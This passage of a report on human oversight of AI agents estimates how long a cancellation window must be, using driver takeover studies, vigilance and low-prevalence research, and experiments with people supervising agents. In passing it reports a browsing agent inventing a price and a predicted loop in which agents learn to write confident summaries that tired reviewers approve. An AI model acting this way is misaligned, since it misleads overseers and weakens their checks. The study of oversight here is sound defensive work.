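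The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's lean on whether to expand or end the programme shifted the analysts' answers by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The trial was small and used a single invented task, and Anthropic was studying its own product. As KIberblick points out, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even with these limitations, the effect on the four decisions is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

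For cancellation windows, the trial's main limit is that both options were always defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake. The 86% therefore can't be used to estimate how often people miss errors. It is little help in predicting whether the manager would accept a plain error, such as 5,000 recipients instead of 300. It is more relevant to matters of judgement, such as whether the apology should offer a refund. If the alert includes the agent's reasons for offering one, the manager may simply adopt them. A longer window might not help much, since the analysts had about an hour for the whole task and still mostly followed the agent, but this is a guess because the trial didn't compare different amounts of time. It seems wise for the alert to put the facts of the action before the agent's reasons.

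### The response assumption behind the Boeing 737 MAX

A design can also fail because engineers measure people's responses under conditions that are too easy. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. These readings led MCAS, part of the flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly.

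In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a fault and immediately act to correct it. This assumption followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Partly because of this assumption, Boeing classified the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the classification determined how strict the system's design requirements were.

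Boeing tested the fault with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the unwanted movement of the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

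The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared the assumption with what the crews did in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over about 6 minutes. The crew countered each push, though not fully towards the end, but did not carry out the procedure that would have stopped the pushes. A different crew had faced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight. They also countered several pushes before switching off the electric trim, and landed safely. The crew of the second aircraft that crashed switched off the electric trim too, but the plane was already badly out of balance, and the flight data suggest that they later switched the trim back on.

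The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers account for every alert that could accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. It also called for design standards for systems that direct pilots to the most important action when there are many alerts.

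The shop could make a similar mistake in its tests, although the pilots had a far harder task than a manager with a cancel button. A broken link to the order database might cause the agent to select all 5,000 customers, and also set off warnings about failed orders and an exceeded mail quota. If the shop has timed the manager's response only to a single alert on a quiet screen, it doesn't know how long the manager would need when all these warnings appear together. At least some trials should include the other warnings a real fault would cause.

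### Adding up the steps

Responding to the shop's notice typically takes about 17 seconds, not counting the time to decide: 1 second to react, 10 to read the notice, 5 to read the original request and 1 to press cancel. In the 60-second window from section 1, the alert and the mail tool take up 10 seconds, so the manager has about 33 seconds left to decide. If the manager takes 3 seconds to react and reads at the slow speed, only about 19 seconds remain. That may be enough to recognise a wrong number, but probably not to look up the orders.

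The median of 10 seconds in section 2's examples is therefore too low for this kind of alert, since reading the notice alone takes that long. With a median of 20 seconds, a late rate of 5% requires a D of about 46 seconds if σ is 0.5, and about 104 seconds if σ is 1. A smaller σ may be realistic for someone who is already paying attention and only has to read and press a button. The larger σ is safer if the manager sometimes has to check the facts elsewhere.

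The table lists the separate steps. The slow times were measured in different ways and are not all the same percentile, so the shop can use them for a first estimate but not in place of its own trials.

| Step | Typical time | Slow case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button at an expected signal | 0.23 s | over 1 s, in at most about 3% of trials | Woods and colleagues |
| First response to a surprise | 1 s | 3 s | Thackray and Touchstone |
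| Recover clear thinking after a startling alarm | 30 s | 60 s | Thackray and Touchstone |
| Read a 40-word notice | 10 s | 18 s | Brysbaert |
| Read a 20-word request | 5 s | 9 s | Brysbaert |
| Inspect 100 lines of code | 12 min | 40 min | Common inspection guidelines |
| Judge a simulated plant fault | 0.87 times the time allowed | 2.6 times the time allowed | UK Atomic Energy Authority experiments, in Thackray and Touchstone |

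## What driver takeover studies show about time budgets

A manager who is busy with something else when the alert arrives will need longer to respond than one who is already looking at the screen. Drivers of partly automated cars are in much the same position. In conditionally automated driving, the car steers and brakes by itself, and the driver may read or watch a video. When the car approaches something it can't handle, such as roadworks, it issues a takeover request. The driver has a limited time to put the video aside, work out what is happening and take control. Researchers have timed thousands of people doing this, nearly all of them in driving simulators.

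Studies usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the obstacle, or another limit, if it kept its lane and speed.

A cancellation window is also a time budget. Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, so it leaves out the time the driver still needs to get around the obstacle. The manager, however, has nothing left to do after pressing cancel, so the same measure would include everything except the time the mail tool takes to stop.

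### Takeover times and what changes them

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 results from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Each mean covers a group of drivers in one set of conditions, so individual drivers vary even more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, repeats this average and range.

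The extremes come from very different tasks. The 19.79-second figure comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds on average.

Takeover times have the same long tail of slow cases as other response times, so Liang and colleagues warn against setting a budget from the mean. If the times are lognormal, each group's σ can be calculated from its mean and standard deviation. Across the review's 28 examples, σ ranges from about 0.26 to 0.56, so the 95th percentile is 1.5 to 2.5 times the median. This spread is much narrower than in section 2's examples, where σ is 1. As with the nuclear crews in section 2, the response times of people in a simulator probably vary less than the manager's would.

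The examples also show how much particular conditions matter:

| What differed | Drivers and setting | Mean takeover time | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or heavy traffic | Younger drivers, no side task | 2.58 s or 3.52 s | Körber and colleagues |
| No side task or a phone conversation | Younger drivers, light traffic | 2.58 s or 2.76 s | Körber and colleagues |
| Younger or older drivers | Heavy traffic, no side task | 3.52 s or 3.41 s | Körber and colleagues |
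| Younger or older drivers | Reading, light traffic | 3.61 s or 4.33 s | Li and colleagues |
| Visual alert alone or with vibration | Watching a video | 2.42 s or 1.88 s | Yoon and colleagues |

The two comparisons by age gave opposite results, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age either. They suggest that takeover times depend largely on motivation, and that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

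In direct comparisons, drivers holding a device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over, while looking at something hands-free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although this estimate comes from five or fewer studies. This is a reason for the shop to make its alert audible, even if a second or so matters less in a 60-second window than in a car.

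Practice also had a strong effect. Drivers took over about 1 second faster the second time than the first. The manager's time on the tenth drill in a row is therefore probably shorter than the time the manager would need to respond to a real bad batch.

Simulators may not give the right absolute times. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers in test vehicles from four manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. These drivers were testing the cars on real roads and were presumably more alert than someone watching a video, so the difference doesn't show how quickly ordinary drivers would respond.

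### How the time budget changes the response

Drivers who have more time to take over tend to use more of it. In experiments that compared a short budget with a long one, drivers with the long budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average, according to Zhang and colleagues. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 seconds and 3.04 with 7 seconds.

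Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with a few seconds to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking over, so a slower response can be a better one.

Takeover time doesn't rise in proportion to the time budget. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds, and their drivers still took only about 2 to 3 seconds. Politis and colleagues' drivers also had 60 seconds but took almost 20, possibly because a countdown showed them how long they could wait. If so, a countdown on the shop's alert might encourage the manager to finish an invoice before responding.

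This is a problem for the method in section 2, which uses the same spread of required times for every delay. Suppose the shop tests a 60-second window and finds a median of 20 seconds and a σ of 1. If the mail tool needs 2 seconds to stop, about 14% of cancellations will be late. Doubling the window to 120 seconds would cut the late rate to about 4% if the manager responded just as quickly. But if the median rose to 30 seconds because the manager felt less hurried, the late rate would be about 9%, and about half the expected improvement would be lost.

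People respond faster when the window is shorter, but their responses can be worse. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, drivers who had little time reacted quickly but hazardously, for example by braking or steering severely. A hurried manager might likewise miss the mistake (see section 2). The shop should therefore run its trials with the delay it plans to use, and repeat them if it changes the delay.

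When budgets are short, the studies' mean takeover times also exclude the slowest drivers, because a driver who doesn't react before the collision has no takeover time. The shop can avoid this by continuing each trial after the window closes.

### The buffer rule and its limits

Liang and colleagues recommend that a car set its time budget with a simple rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

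The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre without rushing and allows for errors in the prediction. The review estimated a suitable length by subtracting ten studies' average takeover times from the time budgets they recommended. The buffers averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover times 2.65 seconds, so the review suggests that the best buffer can be two to three times the takeover time.

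This is a rough estimate. The ten buffers range from about 4 to 12 seconds. In six of the eight studies that tested more than one budget, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, so a longer one might have done better. The studies also used different standards for a good takeover. The most common budget in experiments is 7 seconds, which comes from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues. They noted that drivers given that long still had poor awareness of the situation.

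The review also proposes that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Outcomes improve with more time until the budget comfortably exceeds the takeover time. After that, safety stays high but stops improving, and the overall outcome slowly worsens because takeovers become inefficient and less comfortable. A driver who gets a request long before any hazard is visible may also mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

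The inverted U is a hypothesis drawn from earlier findings, and nobody has fitted the full curve to data. Where the peak lies is also unclear. Wan and Wu considered 10 seconds acceptable, whereas the older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. Part of the disagreement comes from combining safety with comfort and efficiency, since a budget can be too long for smooth traffic but not too long for safety.

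False alarms probably matter less for the length of a cancellation window. The manager's alert describes an action the agent has already committed to, so the manager doesn't have to wait for the problem to become visible. But if the window is very long, the manager may put off reading the alert and then forget it.

### Budgets that adapt to the driver

A fixed budget is too short for some drivers and unnecessarily long for others. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied how a car might adjust the budget. They put 57 drivers through nine simulated takeovers each at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task. Drivers always had 7 seconds before reaching a collision ahead. After each takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked.

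All the takeovers ended without an accident, but drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Their preferences closely followed this line:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 seconds

Drivers who took 2 seconds to respond wanted about 7.9 seconds in total, and those who took 5 seconds wanted about 10.4. The buffer they preferred beyond their response time stayed fairly stable, between 5 and 6.5 seconds. The proposed rule adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, a driver whose predicted time rises from 3.0 to 3.1 seconds therefore gets almost a second less in total.

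The rule came closer to the drivers' stated preferences than a fixed 7 seconds did, but it reduced the average error by only 13%. The rule's two buffers also came from the same drivers' answers, so the gain might be smaller for a new group. None of the drivers in the study drove with an adaptive budget.

Takeovers also went best when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds. But every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who responded within about a second had a 6-second buffer. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more time from the benefit of being a quick driver, or show whether a buffer of 8 or 10 seconds would have been better or worse.

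In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) limits the approach to takeovers the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway section. If another car suddenly brakes, there is no spare time to allocate and the automation has to respond itself. A cancellation window is closer to a foreseeable takeover, because software decides when the emails leave.

The shop could therefore adapt its window to each action. A simple version would predict the manager's response time from the length of the alert and whether the manager has used the computer in the last few minutes. An average reader takes about 28 seconds longer to read a 150-word apology than a 40-word notice, so the mail tool could add that time automatically. Predicting distraction is harder. In their review, Liang and colleagues describe steering and pedal sensors as well-tested predictors of takeover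 time, but consider cameras that track the driver's attention less established. The shop would have to check that its predictors work before using them to shorten a window.

A system can adapt the warning as well as the time it allows. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) proposes takeover warnings that suit the individual driver. Its two user studies varied the time budget and compared warnings on a head-up display with warnings lower down, while participants typed or searched for something on a screen. For the manager, the equivalent might be a short alert on the phone and a fuller one on the computer.

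### Putting a hand on the wheel and regaining understanding

A driver can take hold of the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. A TinyFish article about human oversight of agents describes a simulator study with 79 people. Drivers who had been reading or watching a video returned their hands to the wheel as quickly as those who had been watching the road, but then drifted 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane.

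TinyFish doesn't name the study, but the description fits *Is take-over time all that matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016), which compared drivers who were writing an email, reading or watching a video. The result is good evidence that moving quickly and driving well are separate things. It doesn't show that the distracted drivers were in danger, because the situations were not critical and 8 or 9 centimetres is a small part of a lane's width.

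Other measurements suggest that recovery takes longer than the takeover. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 takeovers by 58 drivers in a simulated city. The drivers were playing a puzzle game on a phone when the car gave them a 5-second warning. The share of time they spent looking away from the road settled about 2 seconds after they took over. Their pupil size, which indicates mental effort, settled after about 6 seconds, their steering after about 8, and their speed after 8 to 10. Their skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, had not settled when the measurements ended.

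The steering and speed figures probably don't measure recovery alone. The drivers took over to deal with pedestrian crossings, change lanes at a complicated junction or park, and even a fully alert driver has to steer and change speed for these tasks. But it is plausible that drivers look back at the road first and drive steadily only later, as the results show.

Estimates of takeover time depend heavily on how it is measured. Gruden and colleagues also describe three studies by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" once they felt in full control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In a separate study, about a quarter of drivers still had trouble staying in their lane more than five minutes after taking over.

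The manager could similarly act before understanding the situation. TinyFish makes this comparison for approval requests, where clicking takes less time than understanding what the click approves. During a cancellation window, the manager might quickly dismiss the alert or cancel out of habit. The shop can't distinguish either from a considered decision if it records only the time of the click. It should mix good and bad batches in its trials and check whether the manager cancels the right ones. It could also ask the manager afterwards what was wrong with each cancelled batch.

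### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulators face the same question for cars on public roads. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads for long periods. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

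When the car issues a transition demand, it must immediately suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for something else, such as a film, so the driver doesn't have to decide to stop watching. UNECE presents this as a measure against misunderstanding or misuse by the driver. The mail tool can't switch off everything else the manager is doing, but it could bring the alert to the front of the screen. The car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand either, and handheld devices caused some of the longest delays in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

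If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing down and stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), later amendments added provisions for this manoeuvre and raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. Accounts of the regulation usually give 10 seconds after the transition demand as the earliest the car may start the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. Liang notes that Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over. If those accounts are right, the 10 seconds is a minimum wait before the car acts, not a measurement of how long drivers need.

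What happens when the time runs out matters as much as how much time there is. A car that stops itself when the driver falls asleep can cope with a time budget that is too short for some drivers. Stopping can be dangerous on a motorway, but it is usually better than driving on without anyone in control. A cancellation window that carries out the action by default has no such protection. If the manager falls asleep, 5,000 emails go out, so the window has to be long enough to allow for slow responses.

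### How far the comparison holds

A driver is always in the car and usually within reach of the controls, but the manager who can cancel an agent's action may be in another building. Takeover times therefore apply only when somebody is present during the delay, and adding the buffer used for drivers doesn't make the manager more likely to be there.

The driver also has less to decide at first. A takeover request always requires action, even if the driver then has to choose between braking and changing lanes, whereas most of the manager's alerts concern harmless batches and require none. The manager spends most of the time reading the alert and judging the batch, which takeover studies hardly measure. That is why the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is far below the 17 seconds that section 3 estimated for the manager, which doesn't include any time to decide.

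Urgency probably widens this gap. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how takeover times change when only one condition differs. They estimated a mean of 2.15 seconds for a typical experiment with a high risk of collision, and 3.43 seconds, or 60% longer, when urgency was low and everything else was the same. An email alert carries no physical danger, so the manager may feel even less pressure to respond at once.

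On the other hand, the manager has a much easier task after deciding, because cancelling takes one button press, while a driver has to control a moving car and a bad manoeuvre can cause a crash. A hold button could also let the manager pause the countdown before deciding. Most of a driver's 6-second buffer therefore has no equivalent in a cancellation window.

The manager still needs a margin for slow responses, but the percentile method in section 2 already provides one. In section 3, D is about 46 seconds and the median required time is 20 seconds, which leaves about 26 seconds to spare in a typical case. Adding a buffer of two to three times the response time, as the driving review suggests, would lengthen the delay by another 40 to 60 seconds, mostly to allow for a manoeuvre that the manager never has to make.

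## How detection falls when people watch for rare errors

Almost all of the shop manager's alerts describe harmless batches, so the manager is watching for rare errors. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when the errors are rare, and also the longer they watch for them. A longer cancellation delay does little to reduce either effect.

### Mackworth's clock experiments

In 1943, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and report whenever it occasionally jumped two steps. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that sessions lasted more than two hours, and that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. Accounts of the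 experiment usually report that people caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and just under 75% after that.

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and report that responses also slow during a long watch. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

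These results apply most directly to someone who follows an agent's work for an hour at a time. A manager who gets three alerts a day doesn't watch continuously, so the rarity of bad batches probably matters more than the time spent watching.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons people miss errors: they can't tell good from bad well enough, or they need too much evidence before acting. Suppose the manager forms an impression of how wrong each batch looks. Good batches average 0 on this scale and bad ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager cancels a batch when the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here.

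| Case | d′ | Criterion | Bad batches cancelled | Good batches cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |

A stricter criterion and lower sensitivity both reduce the detection rate, but only a stricter criterion also reduces the number of good batches cancelled. The shop therefore needs to record cancellations of both good and bad batches to know which problem it has.

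A strict criterion can be reasonable. If b is the share of batches that are bad, L the loss from a bad batch and C the cost of cancelling a good one, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

criterion = d′/2 + ln[((1 − b)/b) × (C/L)]/d′

Suppose 1 batch in 1,000 is bad and redoing a good batch costs $5. If letting a bad batch through costs $10,000, the best criterion is about 0.65, at which the manager cancels 91% of bad batches and 26% of good ones. If it costs only $1,000, the best criterion is about 1.8, at which the manager cancels 58% of bad batches and fewer than 4% of good ones. A manager who lets doubtful batches through may therefore be weighing the costs correctly. With the higher loss, though, few managers would put up with cancelling a quarter of their good batches, even if it saved money on average.

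### Why detection falls during a long watch

One explanation is that people's criterion becomes stricter, meaning they need more evidence before they report a target. False alarms often fall along with correct detections, as they would under a stricter criterion. People may start out expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this idea.

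Another explanation is that sustained watching depletes attention, so people become worse at telling targets from non-targets. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues offers some support. Across 138 conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 standardised units between the start and end of a watch. The decline depended on the task:

- When people had to compare brightness, loudness or another physical quantity with a standard held in memory, the predicted decline rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest.
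- When they judged digits or other symbols and everything they needed was in view, it rose from near zero to about 0.5.
- The largest average decline in any category, 0.91, came from slow tasks with physical differences and nothing to remember. This fits the depletion theory poorly, but it rests on only seven conditions.

The manager's task is slow, involves symbols and requires remembering the original request. Only three conditions in the meta-analysis had all these features, and their average decline was 0.78. One condition matched an alert that repeats the request, and it showed no decline. This is far too little evidence to decide how an alert should look.

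Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may also be an artefact. If people already raise almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can't reduce them further, and the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals. When they compared the targets only with similar non-targets, such as other animals, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the criterion shift remained. Other researchers dispute how widely this applies.

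A third possibility is that people get bored and their attention wanders, so they miss everything for a while and then perform normally again. In one large dataset, a reanalysis that allowed for such lapses found evidence of them rather than of a decline in sensitivity. Mackworth's telephone call also fits boredom better than depletion, because a call gives a person a change but little rest.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single explanation will cover all the results and that several causes often operate at once. This seems the most reasonable conclusion, since the evidence for each cause comes from different tasks.

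### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target was cut from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Training doesn't remove the effect, which also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers.

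These experiments are more like the manager's task than Mackworth's clock is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use brief signals, while a screening image stays visible until the person moves on. An alert can likewise stay on the screen until the time to cancel runs out.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (an average criterion shift of 1.80 standardised units), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few studies tested rates below 1%. If only 1 in 1,000 of the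 shop's batches is bad, that is rarer than in most of these experiments, and the manager could do worse than the participants did.

Immediate feedback on each answer made the shift larger, probably because it kept reminding people that targets were rare. Telling the manager after every harmless batch that all went well might have the same effect.

People who rarely find a target also tend to stop looking sooner. When Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly, detection of rare targets didn't improve. People given more time don't necessarily spend it looking. *Errors in visual search* found that people tend to miss hard-to-see targets repeatedly but miss clearly visible ones almost at random. It suggests that little except more time and attention will reduce those random misses.

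Whether a second look helps depends on why the manager misses bad batches. If the manager misses 20% of them at random, a second, independent look would cut that to 4%. But if the manager misses them because the alert doesn't show the number of recipients, looking at the same alert again won't help.

### Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Detection rates are low in the experiments on supervising agents, which are small and mostly involve longer tasks than checking an email batch. In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where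 they didn't resolve it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a failed check pointed to a defect, they readily identified it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that more time would have helped them catch the defects they missed, because a person who finds a defect also needs time to fix it.

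A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference was statistically significant, though 11 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 participants. In the first, people used the agent live. When asked for the cost of visiting an aquarium, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six cases and made one up. Participants noticed in three of those cases, but none then worked out the correct answer.

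In the third study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes. The results imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with the ordinary display and the same number with one designed to make checking easier. Participants who missed an error looked for about as long as those who caught one, averaging 252 seconds compared with 271 on the ordinary display, and 234 compared with 230 on the new one. The new display also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.6.

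In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working alongside several agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors in three experiments. These figures understate how well a person would do alone, because the agents also caught many errors.

Someone can also notice an error and still have no chance to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which agents failed and reports that the opportunity to intervene came late or not at all in 54 of 60 cases. A cancellation window could help in some of these cases, but the figure doesn't measure how often agents cause such problems, because the collection contains only failures.

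### Approval fatigue and the loss of skill

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the effects clear.

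This is good evidence that approval fatigue exists, but it doesn't show how quickly detection falls with each extra prompt. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models such a decline, but acknowledges that the curve's shape is an assumption and that it had no measured curve for people reviewing agents' actions to draw on.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears away the skills it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). As agents do more of the work, people get less practice at it and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when something rare goes wrong. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on the approvals of tired users may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

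The evidence they cite supports parts of this argument:

- Research on older forms of automation shows that people can lose track of a system that they no longer control themselves.
- An observational study of colonoscopy raised concerns that doctors lose skill after working with AI. It concerned AI that assists doctors, not agents that act for them.
- Measurements of brain activity showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent.
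- Interviews with 17 experienced developers, which Dhanorkar and Passi report in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), revealed shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Interviews can't show whether those developers had become worse at finding errors.

None of these studies measured the same people's ability to catch agents' errors before and after months of supervision. The claim is plausible, and the colonoscopy study makes it more so, but the size of the effect on agent supervisors is unknown. The feedback loop is a prediction about training, and the paper reports no observation of it.

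Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This reply is reasonable for long coding tasks but weaker for the shop's email alert, which a person can learn to check in much the same way each time.

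### Why a longer delay can't make up for a missed error

A manager who decides that a bad batch is fine will dismiss the alert whether 10 seconds or 10 hours remain. With a detection rate of 80%, one bad batch in five will go through however long the delay is, even if the manager is always present.

In section 2's example, the shop stops 69% of bad batches. An endless delay would raise this only to 72% if attendance stayed the same. Raising the manager's detection rate from 80% to 90% would raise the share stopped from 69% to 78% with the same delay. If the manager caught only 54% of errors, as in the study of the browsing agent, the shop would stop 47% of bad batches with the original delay and 49% with an endless one.

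To check whether a short delay makes the manager rush and miss errors, the shop can plant bad batches under the planned delay and under one twice as long. If the manager catches about the same share under both, the extra time isn't helping them recognise errors. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 90%, though, takes about 200 planted batches at each delay.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

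There is good laboratory evidence that breaks help people who watch continuously. It includes Mackworth's half-hour break and an experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which a 30-second interruption every 5 minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. There is less reason to expect breaks to help a manager who already spends most of the day on other work.

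Sending fewer alerts is a sensible response to approval fatigue, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumed that users become more likely to approve with each prompt, and found in simulation that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

Filtering also may not make errors common enough to avoid the low-prevalence effect. Suppose a filter lets 95% of good batches through without an alert and sends an alert for every bad one. The share of alerts that are for bad batches rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 51, or 2%, which is still in the range where people miss many targets. If the filter also lets one bad batch in ten through without an alert, the manager's detection rate has to rise from 80% to 89% to stop as many bad batches as before.

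Planting test cases is the best-supported way to help people catch rare errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers added trials with a planted target and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, with almost no false alarms. Later experiments suggest that the added trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. A manager who practises on wrong recipient lists may therefore get no better at spotting a wrong refund.

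Results from other settings are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity more than having two people check each image. In baggage search, Wolfe and colleagues improved detection with bursts of frequent targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Planting as many cases as these experiments did would also take a lot of work. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary trials, which raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% when real errors are very rare, the shop would have to plant about one bad batch for every three real batches. A few planted batches a month are enough to start measuring the manager's detection rate, but there is little reason to think they would raise it.

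## How long alerts wait for an answer, and what many agents do to the wait

A manager on duty may be in the stockroom with the phone in a pocket when the alert arrives. The 17 seconds that section 3 allowed for reacting, reading and pressing cancel start only when the manager looks at the alert. The required time therefore also includes the acknowledgment time, which runs from when the alert is sent to the person's first sign of having seen it. This is often the longest part. If the manager handles alerts from many agents, alerts also have to wait while the manager deals with earlier ones.

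### Phone notifications and workplace messages

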